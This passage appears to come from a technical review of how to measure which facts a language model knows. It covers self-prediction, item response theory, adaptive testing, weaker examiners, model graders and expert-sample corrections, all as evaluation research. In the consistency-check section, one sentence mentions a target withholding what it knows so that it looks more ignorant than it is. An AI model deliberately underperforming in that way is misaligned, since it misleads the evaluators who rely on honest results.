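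When the models could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether either model's answer was correct. Qwen was the stronger model, with 83.5% accuracy on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%, so it could more often recognise a wrong answer. That advantage disappeared when the models saw only the question. Llama was right in 77.6% of its predictions about itself, and Qwen was right in 78.2% of its predictions about Llama.

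Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness, but the figures for the question alone are weak evidence for this. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would have done equally well. If the question gave neither predictor much useful information, the comparison could hardly reveal an advantage for either. The paper reports similar results for other model families and for models without this training, which makes the conclusion more plausible.

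Other studies report similar results. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their own success. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concerns behaviour instead of knowledge. Given a record of a model's earlier behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's later behaviour better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. Li and colleagues had models rate difficulty for students, with the correct answer in view. These ratings hardly predicted the models' own mistakes, with an average AUC of 0.56, but they were not meant to.

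A target may still hold information that it fails to state. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) trained classifiers on the internal activity of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded after each model read a question but before it began to answer. Classifiers trained on general trivia predicted success on several other knowledge tests better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on mathematical reasoning. These classifiers also learned from a record of right and wrong answers, so this result does not show that the target would predict its own success better than an outside model with the same record.

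### Learning from past answers

The record turns out to matter more than which model reads it. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the MMLU results of eight models at once, which they call a generalized correctness model. They compared it with copies trained on a single target's results and with a method that simply measures the probability of "yes" when a model judges whether an answer is right. All the predictors in this table could see the target's answer:

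| Predictor | ECE, Llama3.1-8B | AUC, Llama3.1-8B | ECE, Gemma3-27B | AUC, Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", no training | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Trained on the target's record | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Trained on eight models' records | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

Training on past results removed most of the calibration error, even for Llama3-70B, a much larger model than the predictor. Using several models' records improved the AUC further.

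These figures are too optimistic for an examiner predicting correctness before it asks a question, because it can't yet see the target's answer. Without the answer, the general predictor, trained on eight models, was still about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one, presumably because models tend to miss the same questions. Seeing the target's chosen option added about 7 points for the general predictor and 4 for the single-target ones. That gain comes mostly from the predictor's own knowledge of the subject and would shrink on facts it doesn't know.

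The general predictor worked well on new models. For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, its calibration error was 0.017, lower than the 0.026 of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. It did less well on new questions. On TriviaQA, its calibration error rose to 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on that dataset. But it ranked answers by their likelihood of being correct practically as well as the other predictor, with an AUC of 0.896 compared with 0.895. As with o3's ratings of the Brazilian questions, much of the error was in the overall level of the predictions, and their ranking was still useful.

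Xiao and colleagues corrected the level by holding back 5% of the new dataset and fitting a curve that converts predicted rates into observed ones, which reduced the calibration error to 0.031. Their datasets contain about 14,000 questions each, so they fitted the curve to roughly 700 graded answers. Five per cent of a 1,000-question map would be only 50 answers, which might be enough to estimate a single shift up or down but not a whole curve.

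### Knowing the target by name

An examiner may also have prior information about the target. Shan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 an AI system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark, then asked what share of the benchmark the system would answer correctly. On one collection of benchmarks, the estimate was about as accurate as one based on four graded answers from the system itself, although the uncertainty range was zero to ten answers. On a newer collection, it was as accurate as one based on eight.

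Nearly all of this came from the name. Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs of systems correctly with only the name and the sample questions, against 82.0% with the full description. The advantage faded on eight benchmarks released after Claude's training cutoff, where Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, a difference small enough to be chance. An examiner will therefore know least about new or unreleased models, which are the ones a developer most wants to map.

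Such an estimate still makes a reasonable starting point if graded answers soon replace it. Shan and colleagues first move Claude's estimate *q* a quarter of the way towards 50%, giving *m* = 0.5 + 0.75 × (*q* − 0.5), and then count it as four answers. After *n* graded answers, of which *k* are correct, the prediction is

(*k* + 4*m*) / (*n* + 4).

If Claude expects 70%, *m* is 0.65. After three correct answers out of eight, the prediction is (3 + 2.6) / 12, or 47%. In their simulations, the starting estimate made almost no difference after about seven answers.

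### Choosing the next question

With difficulties in hand, a tester can use computerized adaptive testing, which chooses each question according to the target's earlier answers. The most informative question is one that the target has an even chance of answering. The Fisher information of a question measures how much its answer will narrow down the target's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

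*I* = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*).

With *a* = 1, a question the target answers correctly half the time has an information value of 0.25, and one it answers correctly 90% of the time has a value of 0.09. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 / √(sum of the values). Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take 45 questions of the first kind or 124 of the second.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to medical questions. The program starts with a random question, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative unused question. It stops after a fixed number of questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes stopping once the standard error is small enough instead. The most informative questions change as a model improves. In a simulation in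 *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), they went from very easy at the start of training to very hard at the end.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites earlier work that cut the number of questions by up to 90%, but notes that such methods usually need a bank of questions with known difficulties. An examiner's own difficulty ratings are a poor substitute, because any consistent error in them shifts the ability estimate by the same amount.

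The share of correct answers in an adaptive test also doesn't measure the share of facts the target knows. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) gives a similar warning about pass rates in general. A well-chosen test keeps every target's score near 50%. Suppose a list has 200 facts with a difficulty of −2, 300 at 0 and 500 at 2, and the target's ability is 0. The program would ask mostly about the middle group, and the target would get about half of those questions right. But adding up the probabilities of a correct answer for the whole list gives 176 + 150 + 60, or about 386 of the 1,000 facts. Results from a search for errors need reweighting for a similar reason.

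### A working procedure

For a knowledge map, the parts fit together like this:

1. **Pilot the probes on several models.** The tester draws facts at random from the fixed list and puts the questions to models from different families, some probably weaker than the target and some stronger. With 20 models, the difficulty of a question that half of them answer correctly has a standard error of about 0.45. If all of them fail, the data show only that the question is hard, which will happen often with obscure facts.
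2. **Fit the difficulties and check the extremes.** The hardest questions need a second look at the answer key, especially if weaker models got them right and stronger ones did not.
3. **Test the target adaptively, with a random sample alongside.** The adaptive questions locate the target's ability quickly. The random ones show whether the predictions hold across the whole list.
4. **Label individual facts by asking.** A predicted chance of 40% can help decide which facts to ask about first, but it cannot establish whether the target knows a particular one.
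5. **Recalibrate when the topic or target changes.** New graded answers show whether the old predictions still apply.

For the last step, suppose the predictions for 100 random questions on a new topic average 60%, and the target gets 45 right. The standard error is about 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Lowering the predictions by 0.6 on the scale of item response theory would roughly correct the average and turn a prediction of 80% into 69%. The tester should then check the AUC on the same questions. If it is close to 0.5, the examiner's predictions don't separate the new facts the target knows from those it doesn't, and shifting them all up or down won't make them useful for that topic.

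## When the examiner is the weaker model

The most capable model has no stronger model to examine it, so testers have to map its knowledge using people, a weaker model, or both. Some of the methods described so far work almost as well with a weaker examiner, and others fail badly.

### The example in reverse

Suppose the two models in the running example swap roles. The examiner now knows 400 of the 1,000 facts, the target knows 600, and both know 360.

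| | Target knows | Target does not know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner knows | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Examiner does not know | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

If the examiner writes one question from memory for each fact it knows, the target answers 360 of 400 correctly. It scores 90%, although it knows only 60% of all the facts. The error is 30 percentage points, compared with 20 when the stronger model was the examiner. It is larger because the formula divides the same covariance, 0.12, by the share of facts the examiner knows, which is now 0.4 instead of 0.6.

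The map also omits 240 of the 600 facts the target knows, or 40%, while the stronger examiner omitted only 10% of what its target knew. Gaps are even harder to find, because the examiner can ask about only 40 of the 400 facts the target lacks. Neither model knows the other 360, as expected from the nesting of unknown facts.

A test like this soon saturates. Suppose the next version of the target knows 800 facts, including 392 of the examiner's 400. Its knowledge has risen by 20 percentage points, but its score has risen by only 8, to 98%. Once a target knows everything the examiner knows, its score stays at 100% however much more it learns. The test can still rank two targets correctly when their scores are far enough apart, but near the top a handful of faulty questions can change which one ranks first.

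Asking about facts the examiner doesn't know doesn't help if the examiner also has to write the answer key. Suppose the tester gives it questions on all 1,000 facts and it answers from memory, guessing where necessary. Its key is right for 400 facts and wrong for 600. The target matches the key on 360 of the 400 correct answers, but is marked wrong on 240 other facts that it knows. If it also repeats the examiner's mistake on 60 of the facts neither knows, it scores 42%, and 300 entries on the map are wrong. The same two models can produce a score of 90% or 42%, depending on whether the examiner or the tester chooses the facts, and neither score is close to the 60% of facts the target knows.

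Wrong answer keys can even reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for questions with two options in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose an examiner answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Target A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and target B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each question has only one wrong answer, so a target agrees with the examiner whenever both are wrong. A therefore agrees with the examiner on 95 questions and B on 85, which gives B the lower score although it answered more questions correctly.

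The proof requires every target to be right wherever the examiner is right, which is only roughly true of real models. With more answer options, wrong answers can also differ. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for the ten best models on MMLU, the models' order still changed a great deal, even though 79% of the key was correct. They also show that a target's score can be as much as 15 points too high or too low even when the model-made key and the true key give the same mark on 85% of its answers.

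### Letting something else supply the key

Both problems arise because the answers come from the examiner's memory, so the obvious remedy is to get them elsewhere. For facts, the examiner can use a fixed list, with documents as privileged information. In the example, a random sample from the list would give a score of about 60% whichever model wrote the questions, because turning a fact into a clear question takes much less ability than knowing it.

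Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, tested the same idea with computer programs in place of documents. Language models take turns writing short programs and asking one another what they print. Running the program gives the answer, so a model can set a question that it cannot answer itself. The game works like this:

1. In each of 50 rounds, every model writes one program, along with nine different wrong answers. It has three attempts.
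2. The question counts only if the program runs without an error and an embedding model finds it different enough from the same model's earlier questions.
3. Every model answers every question, including its own. It sees the correct answer and three of the nine wrong ones in random order, and repeats this until the standard error of its accuracy falls below 5 percentage points.
4. A rating system called TrueSkill compares the models two at a time on each question, counting accuracies within 5 points of each other as a draw. It keeps a mean and an uncertainty for each model's skill, and adjusts both after every comparison.

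Gould and colleagues tested whether weaker models could examine stronger ones. They first ran a game among GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5, then had two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer the questions from that game. The questions clearly separated the two stronger models and left the order of the other four stable. When the stronger models also set questions, the ranking hardly changed.

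The examiners often wrote questions that were too hard for them. In a game with all six models, three began by setting questions they could not answer, and Haiku 3.5 never wrote one that it answered correctly more than 55% of the time. An examiner working from memory could not have supplied a reliable answer key for those questions.

Gould and colleagues also report that models can write questions that favour themselves. They kept only the questions that the model that wrote them answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Four of the five remaining models performed best relative to their rivals on their own questions, and the fifth came close. But part of this advantage comes from the filter, because selecting questions that a model got right will raise its average on them even if it didn't write them to favour itself. The result shows what would happen if examiners checked that they could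 answer each question before asking it, as a tester might be tempted to require.

This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from only two stronger models, both made by the company that made two of the four examiners. Predicting a program's output is also a skill, so a model may manage a program it has never seen by working through the steps, but it can't work out an unfamiliar person's birthplace that way. The game ranks the models, which requires only that some questions separate them. It doesn't show what share of any subject a target has mastered. Gould and colleagues add that all the question writers might share a blind spot, in which case no question would test it.

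### Difficulty beyond the examiner's reach

Even with a sound answer key, a weaker examiner also has to predict which questions will be hard for a target that can do things it cannot. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) approaches this problem through puzzles in which a model must continue a sequence. The puzzles form a new version of the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo first developed in the 1990s.

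Each puzzle starts from a rule, so the answer exists before the question does. One rule is to take the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N and so on. The procedure has three main stages:

1. **Write and run the rule.** Gemini 3.6 Flash writes a rule in ordinary language and runs it several times. The puzzle survives only if the results agree. The later terms become the answer key.
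2. **Rule out other answers.** The program shows more of the sequence until no other rule of similar complexity fits the visible terms but continues differently. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" is too short. If the rule is to repeat the *n*th letter *n* times, the next term is c, but if it is one a and then two of every other letter, the next term is d.
3. **Measure the difficulty.** A small model, usually Qwen3-14B, sees the visible terms and a hint, such as "chemical elements". If some hint leads it to the right continuation, the puzzle is certified. The difficulty depends on how unlikely the hint was and how much the small model had to write.

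In bits, the difficulty is the lowest value, over all the hints that work, of

−log₂ *P*(hint | visible terms) + log₂ *t*,

where *P* is the probability that the small model gives to the hint and *t* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that it uses to reach the answer. If the best hint has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the model uses 4,096 tokens, the difficulty is 10 + 12 = 22 bits. The first term reflects how long it would take to stumble on the hint by guessing, and the second how long it takes to use it.

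Of 151 puzzles, 107 gave consistent results, 71 of those had a single defensible answer, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then tried to give the next five terms. Difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success. A simpler measure, the improbability of the visible terms under the small model, reached −0.68. Much of the predictive power therefore seems to come from how long or unusual a sequence is.

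The scale extends past what the strongest target could do. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate fell below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest puzzle was rated at 380 bits, although few puzzles were rated above 190. However, the small model cannot be too small. Qwen3-8B certified only 32 puzzles, and its scale stopped well before the point where GPT-5.6 Sol would be expected to fail most of the time.

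The examiner here is only partly weak. Qwen3-14B measured the difficulty, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, which also took the test, wrote and ran the rules. The method also depends on puzzles that are easy to construct from the answer but hard to solve from the question. Many factual questions are like this too, once a document supplies the fact, but no rule generates new facts or measures how obscure they are.

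To map factual knowledge, a weaker examiner can instead use other models' past results. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from such results to predict when much larger models would succeed.

### Finding errors with no key at all

A weaker examiner can find some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Suppose a tester asks a target for the birth year, the death year and the age at death of 200 historical figures, putting each question in a separate conversation. A small model can check whether the numbers fit together, even if it has never come across the people. If they don't fit for 30 of the 200, at least 30 of the 600 answers are wrong.

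Goel and colleagues recommend such formal consistency checks for AI models that evaluate others, citing work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr on evaluating superhuman models. Gorbett and colleagues used the same logic when they asked two models about a claim and its opposite to find shared errors.

These checks give a minimum number of errors but not a maximum. In the example, the target got at least 5% of the questions wrong, but it could have gotten half of them wrong. A target that has the wrong birth year and calculates the person's age from it will pass. A failed check also doesn't show which of the three answers is wrong. For a map, consistency checks are therefore most useful for deciding which facts to look up first. If a target withholds what it knows, any of these tests can make it look more ignorant than it is.

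### Grading a stronger model's answers

A tester with no answer key could also show the target's answers to a weaker model and ask it whether they are right. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, as with the factors of a large number. Zhou, Xu and colleagues studied when this works for language models in *Variation in Verification* (2025). Each of 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, then judged the answers of all 15 without seeing the key.

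Most of the checkers recognised correct answers fairly well, but how well they caught wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in the other two areas. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other easily visible errors, while stronger models reasoned coherently from an early mistake.

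On hard problems, checkers made the opposite error. They often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the given one, so when their own was wrong, they rejected a correct answer. Of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, 39.1% contained this kind of mistake. This is the same as the 240-fact problem in the running example, with the examiner producing the answer key as it checks.

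Short factual answers are probably harder for a weaker model to grade than proofs, because they contain no reasoning to check for contradictions. Without the correct year for the sinking of the Vasa, a grader can judge only whether "1628" is plausible, and a stronger target's wrong answers are likely to be plausible too.

#### Does a reference answer solve it?

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely language models could reproduce the marks, from 0 to 7, that experts gave to proofs. It compared graders with help, meaning a correct solution and a marking scheme, to graders without it. The main set had 435 proofs by three strong models. A smaller set had proofs of 36 problems by two much weaker models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average error in points.

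| Grader | Strong solvers | Weak solvers |
|---|---|---|
| o3, with help | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| o3, without help | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with help | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without help | 2.84 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o, with help | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4o, without help | 3.00 | 3.93 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that weaker models' proofs are easier to grade. Their best grader, which takes the median of five o3 runs with help, had an average error of 0.43 on weak solvers' proofs and 0.93 on strong solvers' proofs. They attribute the difference to most of the weak solvers' proofs being wrong, with about 70% scoring zero.

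The table suggests that the weak solvers' proofs were easier to grade only for the better graders, and only when they had help. Without help, every grader did worse on them, some slightly and some considerably. The low errors on the weak solvers are also due in large part to the many proofs that scored zero. A grader that gave every proof a zero would be off by about 0.85 points on the weak solvers and 2.4 on the strong ones, so relative to that baseline, the best grader did no better on the weak solvers. The two sets also contain different problems, which makes a direct comparison uncertain.

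The effect of help is much clearer. On problems that o3 couldn't solve well itself, its marks were 1.4 points higher on average without help than with it. Without help, it gave full marks to one proof that depended on a false inequality, but when it graded the same proof with help, it found the flaw and gave 1 point. Help is not enough for every grader, though, as Llama-3.1-70B was still off by about 3.2 points on the main set with help, compared with 3.9 without.

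Matching a short answer to a key is far easier than following a proof, so a weaker model may well grade accurately enough for a map of factual knowledge. The tester can check this by having people regrade a sample of the target's own replies. Replies from a weaker target would be a poor substitute, because the checkers' performance varied so much in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

### How much human work a weaker grader saves

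Even a biased grader can be useful if people check some of its marks. Suppose a model grades 10,000 of the target's answers and marks 80% of them right. Experts grade a random 200 other answers, marking 90% right, and the model marks 80% of those right too. The model is evidently 10 points too strict, so the tester adds 10 points to its overall figure and gets 90%. In general, the estimate is

average model mark on the large set + average of (expert mark − model mark) on the small set.

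This method is called prediction-powered inference. A refined version gives the model's marks less weight when they are less informative, so in theory the estimate is never less precise than one based on the expert marks alone.

How many expert marks does this save? Dorner and colleagues show that the answer depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the model's marks and the true ones. With unlimited marks from the model, each expert mark is worth at most

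1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

ordinary ones. They then prove that if the grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the target, *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5. An expert mark is then worth at most two, so a weaker grader can at best halve the number the tester needs.

Suppose the target gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the grader makes 100 mistakes marking the answers. If the grader overlooks 30 of the target's errors, it catches the other 70, and its remaining 70 mistakes must be right answers that it marks wrong. So only half of the 140 answers it rejects are wrong. That share stays the same however the grader's mistakes divide, because the number of errors it catches always equals the number of right answers it rejects. With a less accurate grader, the share is lower.

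The best case is a grader that misses no errors and rejects 200 answers. Then *ρ*² is 0.44, and each expert mark is as informative as 1.8 marks without the grader. Estimating the target's score with a standard error of 1 percentage point would take 500 expert marks instead of 900. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the tester would still need experts to mark hundreds of answers.

The theorem assumes that the experts mark a random sample, that the method gives the right answer on average, and that it treats the grader as a black box, without modelling which questions are hard for the grader. If the grader marks answers only as right or wrong, the limit applies to every method that meets these conditions. For graders that give a probability instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference.

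Their experiments suggest that the practical savings are usually smaller. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the key for grading another. With the grader's help, each expert mark was worth more than two unaided ones only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker. It was worth less than two even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, which is somewhat weaker. Using the grader's probabilities helped a little. In earlier studies that they cite, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

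#### Where the limit does not apply

The limit matters most when grading is as hard as answering. If the grader makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the target, the theorem's general form allows an expert mark to be worth up to 20. A small model could be that accurate when comparing the target's replies with a reliable key, even if it could answer few of the questions itself. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to get the key from documents, since a weaker model can then grade the replies more accurately than the target answers the questions.

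Another way to save expert marks is to estimate the grader's error rates once and reuse them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its estimate the rates at which a grader accepts right answers and wrong ones, and can let them vary between groups of answers. In the simplest version of this idea, if the grader accepts a share *A* of all answers, *R* of the right ones and *W* of the wrong ones, the target's true accuracy is

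(*A* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

Acceptance rates measured on a weaker model can make a stronger target look too accurate. Suppose a tester measures them on a weak model and finds that the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. A stronger target then gets 60% of the questions right. The grader still accepts 95% of its right answers, but it also accepts 83% of its wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's. It therefore accepts 90.2% of all the answers, and the formula with the old rates gives an accuracy of 92%. The correct rates give 60%, but *R* − *W* is now only 0.12, so an error of 1 point in the overall acceptance rate would move the result by about 8 points.

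All these methods estimate an average, but a map needs a label for each fact. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers how to divide individual answers between a weak check and a strong one, such as a person with a reference book. It assumes at first that the weak check's scores are calibrated against the strong check's verdicts. Under that assumption, the best policy has two thresholds. The tester accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the strong check.

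Calibration alone doesn't make this efficient. A calibrated grader that gave every answer the same score would send them all to the strong check, accept them all, or reject them all. The number of strong checks avoided depends on how many answers the weaker model can score near 0 or 1, which may be very few for facts it doesn't know.

### Teaching a stronger model is a different problem

A weaker model's labels can sometimes train a stronger model to do better than the weaker one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2023 as weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model often became more accurate than its supervisor. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

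(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. A value of 0 means the large model is only as accurate as its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as the correct ones.

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

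| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (ceiling) | 86.3% |

From these averages, the students recovered 3.3 of 7.1 points, or about 46% of the gap. The usual explanation had been that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has, and Goel and colleagues found that the student also learns new things from its supervisor. It correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong. They therefore put the true ceiling higher, at 89.2%, which would lower the recovered share to about a third. Students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own, but this relationship was much weaker after accounting for the difference in accuracy.

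A weak model's ability to train a stronger one doesn't show that it can test one, because wrong labels have different effects in training and testing. A student in training can draw on what it already knows and avoid copying some of its supervisor's mistakes. In a test, the target loses a point whenever it gives the correct answer and the key is wrong. On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels answered correctly 71.9% of the time. A test that used the supervisor's answers as its key would have marked all of those correct answers wrong. Goel and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they had the correct answers.
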